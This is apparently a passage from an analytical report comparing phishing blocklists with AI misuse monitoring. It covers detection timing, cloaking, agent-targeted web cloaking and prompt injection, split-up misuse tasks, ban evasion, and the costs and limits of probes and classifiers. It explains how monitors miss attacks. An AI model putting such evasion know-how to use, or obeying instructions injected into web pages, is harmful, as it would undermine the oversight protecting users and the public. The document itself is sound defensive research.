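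But Li and Bawa expected to block only 25 percent more phishing attempts, not twelve times as many. Perhaps most visits are to sites that last much longer than ten minutes, which would fit the concentration of victims in the Golden Hour data. Or perhaps Google usually needs more than ten minutes to judge a site, and the shortest-lived sites are gone by then.

The live check also has gaps. Chrome goes back to the stored list for a while if Google's server repeatedly fails to respond. When Google announced the change, it was also introducing a way for pages to load while the check was still running, which saves time but could briefly expose the user to a harmful page.

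The bigger problem is still sites that Google hasn't judged yet. In the calculation above, a live check protects no one who arrives in the first five minutes. Sheng and colleagues found long ago that most blocklists caught under 20 percent of phishing sites at "hour zero", the start of their test. In the Golden Hour timeline, live checks would probably have shortened the time between detection and full protection, but not the nine hours before detection.

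AI monitors run on the same service as the model, so they don't have this delivery problem. If they act too late, the delay is in detecting the misuse, assessing it or deciding how to respond.

### From delay to harm prevented

A simple formula connects timing with coverage:

harm prevented = coverage × share of harm still to come at the flag × effect of the action

Each term is a number between zero and one. Those 20 campaigns show why coverage should be a share of the harm rather than of the cases. The effect of the action is the proportion of the remaining harm that the warning, block or ban stops.

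Suppose a blocklist has 90 percent coverage, 37 percent of the harm is still to come when it flags a site, and its warnings stop 80 percent of that:

0.9 × 0.37 × 0.8 = 0.27

A defence that catches nine attacks in ten, with a warning that nearly always works, prevents only about a quarter of the harm. Catching every attack would raise that share to 30 percent, and a perfect warning would raise it to 33 percent. Flagging every site before the first victim would raise it to 72 percent.

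The 0.37 comes from Golden Hour and is, strictly speaking, too low. The formula needs the harm that would have followed detection if nobody had acted, but the victims the study counted after detection were only those who got through despite the warnings and other defences. If those defences stopped 80 percent of the later harm, the 37 victims after detection, out of every 100, were the remaining fifth of 185. Adding the 63 victims before detection gives 248, so 75 percent of the harm was still to come, and the blocklist prevented 54 percent of the harm overall. AI companies have the same problem with their own logs, which contain the misuse that continued after a flag but not the misuse the flag prevented.

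The formula also treats the three terms as independent. If a blocklist is slowest on the largest attacks, multiplying its average scores will overstate what it prevents. A more careful method is to multiply the terms for each attack and then add the results.

### One dangerous answer

A person who asks a model for dangerous instructions has them as soon as the text arrives. If the monitor flags the answer a minute later, it can no longer prevent any of the harm from that answer. The middle term is then zero, and so is the product, however good the coverage.

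Late detection matters less in phishing than in AI misuse, because a company can often secure the account before the thief uses the password. In the Golden Hour data, a fraudulent transaction came 5.19 days after the victim's visit on average, although the quickest came in under an hour. An AI company can't make instructions useless once somebody has read them. It can close the account to prevent follow-up questions, and alert the authorities if the user still has to buy materials or find a target.

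This is why the companies run classifiers and probes while the model is generating an answer, so they can stop it before it is complete. Stopping an answer halfway doesn't necessarily prevent half the harm, because the first half may be background that anyone could look up, or it may contain the one detail the user was missing.

The effect of the action is also uncertain, because a blocked user can try again. Suppose a classifier stops 90 percent of dangerous answers before any text goes out, but half of the blocked users get the same help by rewording the request or using another model. The classifier then prevents 0.9 × 1 × 0.5, or 45 percent, of the harm. The timing is already perfect in this example, and the effect of the block has the most room for improvement.

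### A long agent task

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search, email or a programming environment. It may do a lot of harmless work before it does anything harmful, so a monitor has some time to act, but the monitor can also act too soon.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests how well monitors time their flags. It defines a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes with the act that completes the harm. One example is a phishing attack in a 72-message transcript. The user asks the agent, one small request at a time, to look up a company's staff portal, write an email that seems to come from the IT department, and set up an email account. The window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email to employees. The agent then collects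 the passwords that come back and logs in. The window closes at message 68, when the agent sends the stolen data to the attacker.

The benchmark has about 6,200 such records. In 582 of them, a user splits a harmful goal into three to 13 innocent-looking requests, and another 582 mix harmless requests with harmful ones. Another 583 are harmless counterparts, and 1,644 are versions in which the agent refuses. The remaining 2,828 test prompt injection, in which an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent either obeys or refuses. The user isn't the attacker in those cases, so the split-up tasks are closer to ordinary misuse.

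The team tried 17 monitor set-ups. The table gives results on split-up tasks for four that used Google's Gemma 4 model. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful record higher than a random harmless one, so random guessing would get 0.5. For the other two columns, the monitors could flag at most 10 percent of harmless records.

| What the monitor does | AUC | Harmful records flagged at any point | First flag inside the harm window |
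|---|---|---|---|
| Reads one agent message at a time | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the conversation so far and judges the requests together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Reads the conversation so far and judges the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Picks out suspicious passages, then scores them | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Of the four monitors, the one with the best AUC had the worst timing. On prompt injection, the monitor that judged the agent's latest action first flagged inside the window 95 percent of the time, but the one that judged the requests together did little better than chance at telling harmful records from harmless ones.

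Nearly all of the mistimed flags on split-up tasks came too early. By the formula, a flag before the window is ideal because all of the harm is still to come, but Pramod and colleagues count it as a miss. They do so because stopping an agent before it has done anything wrong disrupts its work, and because the monitor may be reacting to alarming words rather than a harmful act. Of the 21 early flags they examined, many fell on preparatory steps, and in one case the conversation contained nothing harmful yet.

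The limit on false alarms should already discourage flagging everything at the start. But it is loose, since a service that flagged 10 percent of harmless work would be very annoying to use. It also doesn't cover every kind of overreaction, as the records with refusals show. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of the records in which it refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues treat these as false alarms because the agent did no harm. An AI company looking for dangerous users might disagree, because the user did ask for something harmful. The harm window is a good standard for monitors that stop actions, but it is less suitable for those that look for suspicious accounts.

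The exact percentages are also sensitive to how the test was set up. A grace period of four messages before the window opened raised the monitors' scores by 14 to 27 percentage points. Choosing the alarm threshold on separate data, as a real service would have to, lowered Gemma's scores on split-up tasks by about 12 points on average. A single model wrote all the agent's messages and simulated its tools, and another model decided where each window opened on the split-up tasks. When a different model relabelled 40 records, the two models chose exactly the same message in only 67.5 percent of them.

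The benchmark measures time in messages, but in real monitoring the hours that pass also matter. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from its threat investigators, describes an intruder who went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Even if a monitor had flagged exactly the right message, a human review the next day would have been too late for the first attack and much of the second.

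### A campaign that runs for weeks

When someone misuses a model for weeks, a slow flag can still prevent a lot of harm. Anthropic's collection covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it gives a duration for a few of them. Two involve stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use a paying customer's account.

| Operation | Length given | What happened in that time |
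|---|---|---|
| A lone hacktivist using stolen keys | A month | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group, using one stolen key | About three weeks | Broke into a French retail chain and attacked other organisations |
| A researcher planning bird flu experiments from an unsupported country | Several weeks | Exchanged thousands of messages with Anthropic's weaker models |

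For some other cases, the dates allow a rough estimate. Freelancers in Russia started building software for a swarm of attack drones in mid-May 2026, so they had at most about three and a half months. A French advertising agency used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites, which were publishing coordinated articles by 11 September 2025. If Anthropic closed the account in December or later, as the dates of the collection imply, the operation lasted at least eleven weeks.

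Anthropic describes the fake news case as an early disruption because the network's 8,913 articles had hardly any readers. That is reasonable if the harm lies in people being misled. Detection took eleven weeks, which is long, but most of the potential harm may not have happened yet.

In another case, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to produce articles and spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Based on the same dates, the ban came at least two months after the vote. It could prevent later propaganda, but it came too late to prevent any harm to that election.

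Most of the cases give no date for the first harmful request or for the ban, so nobody outside the company can calculate the delay. Even with both dates, it would be unclear when to start counting. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators then found that such requests came through a platform serving dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The classifier caught the request practically immediately, but the platform could have gone undetected for months.

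The same case shows how weak a ban can be. The platform's operator regained access within days and was using new identities within weeks. If a campaign has 30 days left and a ban keeps the operator out for three of them, the effect of the action is only about 0.1. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also reports that an influence operation, probably from Russia, returned.

Sometimes a ban doesn't stop the harm because the user already has what they need. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account but acknowledges that this didn't affect the system, which runs on the customer's own computers with other models. A producer of fake political news in Bangladesh had software that scheduled YouTube videos a month ahead. Closing his Anthropic accounts alone would not have removed the videos already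 scheduled, so Anthropic also needed the video platforms to act.

These durations don't show how long misuse usually lasts, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases from those it had found. A very long campaign may be more likely to attract attention and end up in a threat report, or it may have lasted because the operator is good at staying hidden.

Better figures would need dates from both the AI company and the victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Google's Gemini models and on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's security firm. Together, such sources could show when an attack began and when the attacker lost access to the model.

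AI companies could also publish summary figures for the accounts they ban. Anthropic has studied 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, selecting those with enough detail to analyse the attackers' techniques. For a group of that size, the most useful figure would be the share of harmful requests the model had answered before the first flag. The number of days from that flag to the ban would also be useful.

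## Cloaking: when the inspector sees something else

A blocklist operator can learn about a phishing page within minutes and still not list it, because the page looked harmless when the operator's crawler opened it. Phishers do this by cloaking, which means showing harmless content to inspectors and harmful content to victims. A bank's customer might see a fake login form at the same address where the crawler gets an error message or is redirected to the bank's real website.

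A page is cloaked only if an inspector and a victim who open the same address at the same moment would see different things. Phishers often combine cloaking with other ways to escape a blocklist. Redirection hides the connection between the link in the email and the phishing page, but everyone who follows the link may end up on the same page. Disguise, such as scrambled code, makes a page hard for software to interpret, but the crawler and the victim receive the same file. Phishers can also move the page. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) found that 140 of 1,300 phishing kits could copy the whole site to a new, randomly named folder and send visitors there. Anyone who opens the new address sees the phishing page.

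With server-side cloaking, the attacker's server chooses which page to send based on details of each request, such as its network address and the browser's self-reported name. With client-side cloaking, the server sends everyone the same code, which checks the visitor's browser or behaviour before displaying the phishing page. An inspector may therefore have the code for the phishing page without having seen the page itself. *CrawlPhish* (Zhang, Oest and colleagues, 2021) took advantage of this by forcing a page's code to run along paths it would normally skip and comparing what appeared.

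### What cloaking does to a blocklist

*PhishFarm* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2019) reports the first controlled test of cloaking against blocklists. The researchers put 2,380 harmless copies of PayPal's login page online and reported each one to one of ten anti-phishing organisations. A trial in mid-2017 covered all ten, with 40 sites each, and the main test in mid-2018 covered five, with 396 sites each. In the main test, a sixth of the sites let everyone in, and each of the others used one of five filters. The researchers checked desktop browsers for warnings every ten minutes for three days.

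Cloaking didn't delay the crawlers' first attempt to open a page, which came a median of 50 to 53 minutes after the report for every type of filter. But the crawlers got through to only 61.4 percent of the cloaked sites they tried, compared with 97.4 percent of the open ones. At least one browser later blocked 23.0 percent of the cloaked sites that crawlers had tried and 49.4 percent of the open ones. The average delay before blocking was 238 minutes for cloaked sites and 126 for open ones. According to the paper's abstract, cloaking reduced the likelihood of blocklisting by over 55 percent on average, although the totals for the main test give a reduction of about 54 percent.

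The results for Google and the APWG show how much that average leaves out.

| Who could see the phishing page | Blocked after a report to Google | Blocked after a report to the APWG |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 97% | 58% |
| Phones only | 0% | 0% |
| Desktop browsers in the US | 3% | 34% |
| Desktop browsers outside the US | 95% | 0% |
| Everyone except known security organisations | 11% | 80% |
| Browsers that run the page's scripts | 71% | 0% |

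Google's first visit nearly always came from outside the US, and Google gave up if that visit failed. It therefore caught almost every page meant for foreign visitors and almost none meant for Americans. The APWG did better on the pages meant for Americans but caught none of those meant for foreign visitors. Together, the five organisations caught some of the pages behind every filter except the one for phones.

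Crawlers opened many of the phones-only pages and still no browser blocked any, so that result wasn't really due to cloaking. Excluding those sites, browsers blocked 23.2 percent of the cloaked sites and 40.6 percent of the open ones, so cloaking cut the likelihood of listing by about 43 percent.

Some defences improved after the researchers told the organisations their findings. Between the trial and the main test, the APWG got better at bypassing two of the filters, and PayPal became able to handle pages that needed scripts. The researchers also found that Chrome and Safari on phones had shown no warnings for any test page in either round, because a new Google service meant to save mobile data didn't work properly. Google fixed the service in September 2018, and in a final round of tests the phone-only pages began to reach the blocklists.

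By 2019 the simplest cloaking filters had lost most of their effect on desktop browsers. In the PhishTime experiments, Oest and colleagues reported each page to several organisations at once. Google's blocklist caught every page that showed its phishing content only on phones, typically in 55 minutes, and 88.3 percent of the pages that needed scripts. However, the warnings for the phone-only pages appeared in desktop browsers, where the phishing content wouldn't open. Chrome and Safari on phones, where it did open, showed no warnings for those pages.

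Redirection slowed Google down much more than these filters did. For this experiment the team kept the filters, put a redirecting link in front of each page and reported only the link. When the link came from Bitly, Google took 2 hours and 58 minutes to list the page behind it, compared with 59 minutes without redirection, and coverage fell from 94.2 to 86.1 percent. Google listed the links themselves after about an hour and a half, but a phisher can easily make more links to the same page. When the team also filtered out known crawlers, the time Google took to list pages behind the team's own redirecting domains barely changed, from 2 hours and 48 minutes to 2 hours and 43 minutes, but coverage fell from 88.9 to 84.3 percent.

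The most effective pages required visitors to show they were human by clicking, moving the mouse or solving a CAPTCHA. The team had found eight such pages among 96 real PayPal phishing sites that no blocklist ever caught. It built 324 similar test pages, and Google's list caught none of them, though it caught all 54 pages in a comparison group that only turned away known crawlers. Microsoft's SmartScreen blocklist caught 42.6 percent of one CAPTCHA group, but only because it misclassified the scrambled code as malware. *Wild Wild Phish*, a talk by Doupé, a member of the same research group, reports a similar test in which Chrome blocked none of 150 pages and Microsoft's Edge blocked 21.

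The PhishTime result comes from one round of tests in November 2019, and Google asked the team for details afterwards. It is good evidence that a crawler can open a page, find nothing wrong and miss the attack, but it doesn't show how well Google's list performs today.

### How common cloaking is

Sellers of phishing kits advertise evasion as a feature, according to *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities* (2025). Estimates of the share of kits that have it range from 41 to 96.5 percent, largely because researchers collected different kits and counted different things.

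The lowest figure comes from *Classification of Web Phishing Kits for early detection by platform providers* (2022), which looked for three server-side methods and found at least one in 920 kits. Nearly half of those kits used a file containing a request for crawlers to stay away, which isn't cloaking. In the newer collection from 2020 to 2023, Ousat and colleagues found some form of evasion in 78.2 percent of kits and blocking by network address in 46.1 percent. The methods barely changed over the period, and 126 kits contained an identical set of evasion files. The highest figure comes from an earlier analysis, cited in *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025), that found cloaking in 2,831 of 2,933 kits.

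One kit, though, may produce a single site or thousands. Among live sites, *CrawlPhish* found that client-side cloaking rose from 23.3 percent in 2018 to 33.7 percent in 2019. *PhishLumos* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) examined 6,020 addresses that analysts in Japan had confirmed as phishing between January 2023 and March 2025. Automated scanners had failed to retrieve the phishing content from 77.0 percent of them. This overestimates cloaking, since a scanner also fails when a site has already gone offline. The paper's breakdown puts clear cloaking or deceptive redirection at no more than 38.8 percent.

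Oest and colleagues studied the 183 real PayPal phishing pages that had escaped prompt blocklisting. At least 146 used server-side cloaking and 177 used redirection. The team didn't publish the same counts for the pages that blocklists caught quickly, so it's hard to say how much cloaking helped the 183 escape.

### Crawlers that look more like victims

To counter cloaking, a crawler can pose as a victim, but a fixed disguise has the weakness seen in PhishFarm, where a crawler in the right country for one page was in the wrong country for another. Nakano and colleagues therefore built a crawler that changes its disguise for each site. It first opens the page in a simple way and records the domain, the server's responses and the structure of the returned content. It then looks up similar sites from past attacks and which kinds of visitor did and didn't reach the phishing page. A language model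 uses these cases to suggest a country, a type of network and browser settings, and the crawler tries again with them.

In a 21-day test on 32,487 suspicious addresses, the system used 91 different disguises and improved detection by up to 33.8 percent over a standard set-up. It took about 17 seconds per address. But it focuses on network and browser details, so a page that waits for human behaviour could evade it. It also needs past cases that resemble the new one.

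When a page hides from scanners, the system built by Chiba and colleagues instead looks for other sites that share its hosting, security certificates or registration details, and tries to identify the whole campaign. In tests on 103 past campaigns, its median coverage of a campaign was 100 percent, and it was ahead of the experts' confirmation by a median of about eight days. The system doesn't count hiding as proof of phishing, which is sensible because many legitimate sites turn away unfamiliar visitors too.

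A third possibility is to stop sending a separate inspector. *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (2025) proposes running the analysis in the user's browser, so that the software examines the page the user received. The attacker's server then has no separate inspector to deceive. (Reports that include a screenshot from the victim's browser help for much the same reason.) A monitor on an AI service already has this advantage.

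### Whether an AI user can cloak

The case that cloaking doesn't carry over to AI misuse goes like this:

1. Cloaking works because the inspector and the victim make separate requests, which the attacker can answer differently.
2. The monitor of a hosted AI model reads the same exchange that the user receives.
3. So the user has no way to show the monitor a different exchange, and strict cloaking is impossible.

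The phishing evidence supports the first premise, although "separate visits" would be more accurate than "separate requests". In client-side cloaking, the inspector and the victim can receive the same file from the server, but they open it in separate browsers, and the phishing page appears in only one of them. The premise also depends on the attacker controlling what visitors receive. On an AI service, the company runs the model that writes the answers, and the user controls only the input.

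The second premise is true of a well-built monitor but could be false of a badly built one. To save money, a company might give the monitor a shortened version of a long conversation, or a text description of an image that the model receives in full. Something harmful could then reach one and not the other. This would be close to cloaking, but the company controls both copies and can make them match, whereas a blocklist operator has no control over what a phisher's server sends.

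A user might also write text that the monitor misclassifies. This counts as disguise because the monitor has the same text as everyone else, and a better classifier could solve the problem without any new information.

With those qualifications, the conclusion seems right, but it only rules out giving the monitor a false copy of the exchange. The monitor can still receive an accurate copy that shows too little of what is going on.

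### What a true copy can leave out

People can split harmful work into parts that each look ordinary, or misstate its purpose. A monitor that reads single messages may miss a plan that is obvious from the whole conversation. If it reads only questions or only answers, it may miss what they mean together. A monitor limited to one account can't link that account to another the same person opened, and no company can see what its users ask a competitor's model.

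A monitor with a partial view can miss misuse, much as a crawler can miss phishing when cloaking serves it a fake page, but the remedy is different. Examining the fake page more closely won't help. The monitor's evidence is genuine but incomplete, and the company can often add to it by giving the monitor whole exchanges and longer histories.

In the misuse benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, monitors that read the conversation so far caught more of the split-up tasks than one that read a single message at a time. But each task fit in a single record, so the benchmark didn't test how well a monitor would connect work spread over months or several accounts.

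Connecting the parts can also make flags much more accurate, though this depends on who else does similar work. Suppose one account in 10,000 is preparing an attack that always involves three types of request. Suppose also that 2 percent of innocent accounts make each type. If a monitor flags every account that makes the first type, only about 0.5 percent of its flags are correct. If it flags only accounts that make all three, and innocent users make them independently of one another, 93 percent are correct. But if 1 percent of accounts belong to security professionals who make all three in their normal work, the figure drops to about 1 percent, and a longer history doesn't help much if the attacker's looks like a professional's.

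A probe that reads the model's internal activations may also detect that a request concerns something dangerous, even if the visible answer is bland. But it can't supply facts that were never in the exchange. If a user lies convincingly about who they are or whether they have permission to test a computer system, both the model and the probe have only the lie to work from.

Applying for special access may be the closest an AI user comes to cloaking. A researcher can give the company an honest-looking description of their work and later use the model very differently. The company can still compare the description with the later requests, but if both are part of the same lie, it would need evidence from outside the service to find out.

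### When an AI agent opens a web page

Cloaking in the strict sense can occur when an AI agent browses the web for somebody. An AI company might, for instance, use a scanner to check a link before its agent opens it. The scanner requests the page and gets a harmless article. The agent then makes its own request, and the site sends it a page containing false information or instructions meant to divert it from its task. As in phishing, the attacker controls the server that answers both requests.

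The user is the victim here and is in some ways worse off than a phishing victim. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) points out that people who clicked on a cloaked search result at least saw the page themselves. Someone who sends an agent sees only its answer, so they have little chance of noticing or reporting the page.

To find out how often websites treat agents differently, the team tested 4,705 popular sites in October 2026. They opened each page as Chrome and as a series of declared bots, including AI agents, changing only the name the visitor gave. Because web pages also change on their own, they opened each one three times as Chrome to measure the normal variation. A visitor that called itself ChatGPT-User got the same page as Chrome on 74 percent of sites, a refusal on 21 percent and a different page on 5 percent.

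Most of the altered pages weren't aimed at AI. A bot with an unfamiliar name got an altered page on 2.9 percent of sites, and no AI name raised that rate by more than 1.7 percentage points. Only four sites addressed AI systems in text that browsers didn't receive. Three offered documentation or notes for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, gave AI visitors a bank's sponsored text that it didn't show to people or Google's search crawler.

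Refusals were much more common than hidden content, and they affect safety checks too. A scanner that truthfully identified itself as an AI company's would presumably meet many of the same refusals, unless sites could verify its identity. Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's real agent, which connects from the company's published network addresses, to request 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation of it. The real agent received 77 percent of them.

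Hidden content was rare on popular sites, but that isn't very reassuring, because an attacker would probably build a new site or break into an obscure one. Except in the check with Anthropic's agent, the team couldn't send requests from an AI company's own addresses, so it could have missed pages shown only to genuine agents. It also compared only text, so it would not have noticed a changed image.

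Agents may also reach pages that ordinary crawlers can't. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Agent and two other tools solved a CAPTCHA that stopped most of the other agents tested. Google's list caught none of the PhishTime pages hidden behind a CAPTCHA. An agent that can solve one might enter its user's data on a phishing page that no scanner has examined. But defenders could use the same ability to build better crawlers.

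The AI company still has one advantage over a blocklist operator. Once the agent opens a page, the text becomes part of the model's input, and a monitor on the service can examine that same copy. A site can fool a separate scanner, but it can't send the monitor a different page from the one the model reads. The monitor has to recognise the danger before the agent acts on it, and the scanner's earlier approval doesn't help much with that.

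Chen and colleagues suggest that AI companies also fetch the page as an ordinary browser would, and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. Cloaking itself would then be a warning sign. This would only work if the second request could pass for a person's, and claiming to be a browser isn't always enough. About a tenth of the sites the team tested this way refused a simple program that called itself Chrome but wasn't a full browser.

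## Classifiers and the cost of false alarms

A monitor on an AI service reads the same text as the model, but it has to classify each exchange as harmful or not. A browser with a blocklist has an easier task because Google has already judged the page, and the browser only looks up the result.

### Looking up a page and judging it afresh

Early anti-phishing toolbars used both methods, and *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists* (Sheng and colleagues, 2009) compared them. The researchers tested eight toolbars on 191 phishing sites that were less than 30 minutes old. Most of the blocklists caught less than 20 percent of the sites at first. The blocklists caught 47 to 83 percent after twelve hours, but 63 percent of the campaigns lasted less than two hours.

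Two of the toolbars added heuristics, which are rules that judge a site by its features, so they could warn about a site that nobody had listed. These two caught significantly more at the start. One might expect a tool that guesses to raise more false alarms, but no toolbar flagged any of 15,345 legitimate addresses. (With a sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.02 percent, or about 20,000 wrongful warnings for every hundred million legitimate pages.)

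The sites the heuristics caught took a long time to reach the blocklists. Their operators may have wanted firmer evidence first, since a wrongful listing turns visitors away from a legitimate business.

The two methods are harder to separate today because Google's blocklist consists largely of pages that a classifier flagged, and Enhanced protection also covers pages that aren't on any list.

Storing judgements works well for phishing because many people visit the same page. Google can spend a lot of computing power on one page, share the result with billions of devices, and correct a mistake once for everybody. An AI company has to make a new judgement of every exchange, so it needs a classifier that is accurate and uses little computing power.

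### A cheap check followed by a careful one

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic brought the cost down. The "constitution" is a written set of rules about what to allow and what to block, and Anthropic uses it to generate training examples. This system looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in four steps:

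1. While Claude writes an answer, a linear probe scores the exchange so far. The probe multiplies each number in the model's internal activations by a learned weight and adds up the results.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer goes out as normal. If it rises above the threshold, a second classifier rereads the exchange. This is a version of a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that Anthropic trained for the purpose.
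3. The system combines the two scores: final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.
4. If the final score is too high, the system stops the answer.

A higher score means harm is more likely, and scores can be negative. Suppose the probe gives an exchange 3 and the second classifier gives it −4. The final score is 1.65 − 1.8, or −0.15, so the second classifier's score more than cancels the probe's.

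The probe adds little computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate model needs about 8 billion.

It might seem simpler to let the second classifier decide alone once it has read the exchange. But on about 7,000 exchanges from red-team attacks, the probe's scores and the classifier's scores agreed less than those of two separate classifiers did. Each therefore supplied some evidence that the other lacked, and the combination let fewer attacks through than either one alone. (The team chose the weights for this comparison on the test data itself, which makes the combination look slightly better than it is.)

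The probe has to score each token as it arrives, but its training labels only mark whole exchanges as harmful or harmless. A harmful answer can begin with several harmless sentences, so a probe trained to treat every token of a harmful exchange as harmful would learn to flag innocent openings. To avoid such false alarms, Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't block an answer.

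In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of requests to the second classifier, or 55,000 in a million, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent, or 500 in a million. The second classifier cleared 99 percent of the requests the probe sent it, and the users who made those requests would have noticed nothing.

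The paper compares the 0.05 percent with 0.38 percent for Anthropic's original system from 2025. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the team's own implementation of the older design had a rate of 0.073 percent, and two intermediate versions without probes had rates of 0.038 and 0.036 percent. The final version did clearly reduce compute, to about a fortieth of what it takes to run one Haiku-sized classifier on everything.

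The red-team results are also good, although the numbers are small. Participants in a bounty programme tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight weapons questions in a set. Nobody found one in about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. One attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The older design had 13 such failures in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, but they would produce one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance alone. There is no clear difference from the version that used one classifier on everything, which had two failures in 226,000 attempts.

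Test results also depend a lot on who is trying to break the system. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without probes either, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

### Probes for cyber misuse

Cybersecurity is harder for a classifier because harmful requests closely resemble ordinary programming and security work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on this problem, which led to probes that now run in Google's public Gemini products.

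Their two-stage system passes a prompt if the probe's score is low and flags it at once if the score is very high. A language model judges only the prompts in between. When it judged about 8 percent of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. In counting errors, the team gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

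Long prompts were especially difficult. A probe that averages its scores over the whole text can miss a short harmful passage because the harmless text around it lowers the average. Another common design, which learns how much weight to give each token, raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues got better results with probes that use the highest score from anywhere in the text, but their methods did not much reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the probe.

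Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a newer probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They built it for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. They divided long agent conversations into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled each passage separately. With both monitors set to flag at most 5 percent of a separate set of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1 percent of the harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text, caught 72.7 percent. The team also tried a stricter limit of 1 percent.

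| What the monitor caught | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages, 5% setting | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful conversations, 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmful passages, 1% setting | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmful conversations, 1% setting | 80.2% | 64.9% |

At the 5 percent setting, the two monitors were almost equally good at detecting that a conversation contained harm. The probe was better at locating the harm, which is useful for stopping an agent within the harm window. Its first flag came in or before the first harmful passage in about two-thirds of the harmful conversations.

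Part of the probe's lead may come from its training. The same AI system labelled both the test and the probe's training data of over a million passages, so the probe may have learned that system's labelling tendencies as well as the difference between harmful and harmless work. Kimi K3 was given only a written policy.

In a separate test of single requests at the 1 percent setting, the probe caught 67.6 percent of the harmful requests and Kimi K3 caught 57.6 percent. But the probe also flagged 15 of the 750 harmless requests, while Kimi K3 flagged one. For a company that can tolerate very few false alarms, Kimi K3 might be the better choice on requests like these.

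### Why most flags are wrong

In the earlier example of a million exchanges, only about 8 percent of the flags were right. The share can be even lower for a stricter monitor if misuse is rarer. Suppose 20 of the million exchanges are harmful, and the monitor flags 500 exchanges, including 90 percent of the harmful ones. Then 18 flags are right and 482 are wrong, so fewer than 4 percent are right, even though the false-positive rate is only 0.048 percent.

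The reason is easiest to see in terms of odds:

right flags ÷ wrong flags = (harmful exchanges ÷ harmless exchanges) × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

The first fraction is about 1 in 50,000, and the second is 0.9 ÷ 0.00048, or nearly 1,900. Their product is about 1 in 27. The monitor's flag raises the odds of harm nearly 1,900-fold, but harm is so rare that the flag is still probably wrong.

Better recall would barely change this, because even perfect recall would add only two correct flags. The false-positive rate matters far more, so the next table holds recall at 90 percent.

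| False-positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Wrong flags for each right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 49,999 | 2,778 |
| 1% | 18 | 10,000 | 556 |
| 0.048% | 18 | 482 | 27 |
| 0.0018% | 18 | 18 | 1 |

The figure of 20 harmful exchanges is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If 400 of the million exchanges were harmful and the monitor caught 90 percent of them, 360 of its 500 flags would be correct. A published flag rate of 0.05 percent fits either case, so that rate alone doesn't show how many flags are correct.

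Many studies test on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which hides the problem. For example, *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) reports the accuracy of a new kind of probe on four tasks with balanced test sets. In one task, the probe had to tell whether a user's prompt contradicted the instructions of the company running the service, and its best accuracy was 92.3 percent. If the errors were evenly divided between harmful and harmless prompts, the probe flagged 7.7 percent of the harmless ones. Balanced test sets are a reasonable way to compare probes, but at that rate a million harmless prompts would produce 77,000 false alarms.

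### From a 5 percent test to a real service

The table above overstates performance at strict settings, because recall normally falls when a company raises the threshold to avoid false alarms. Nobody can predict the drop from a result at a 5 percent false alarm rate. Reflection AI's probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages at that rate, but 65.0 percent at a rate of 1 percent. Reaching 0.05 percent would take a further twentyfold cut in false alarms.

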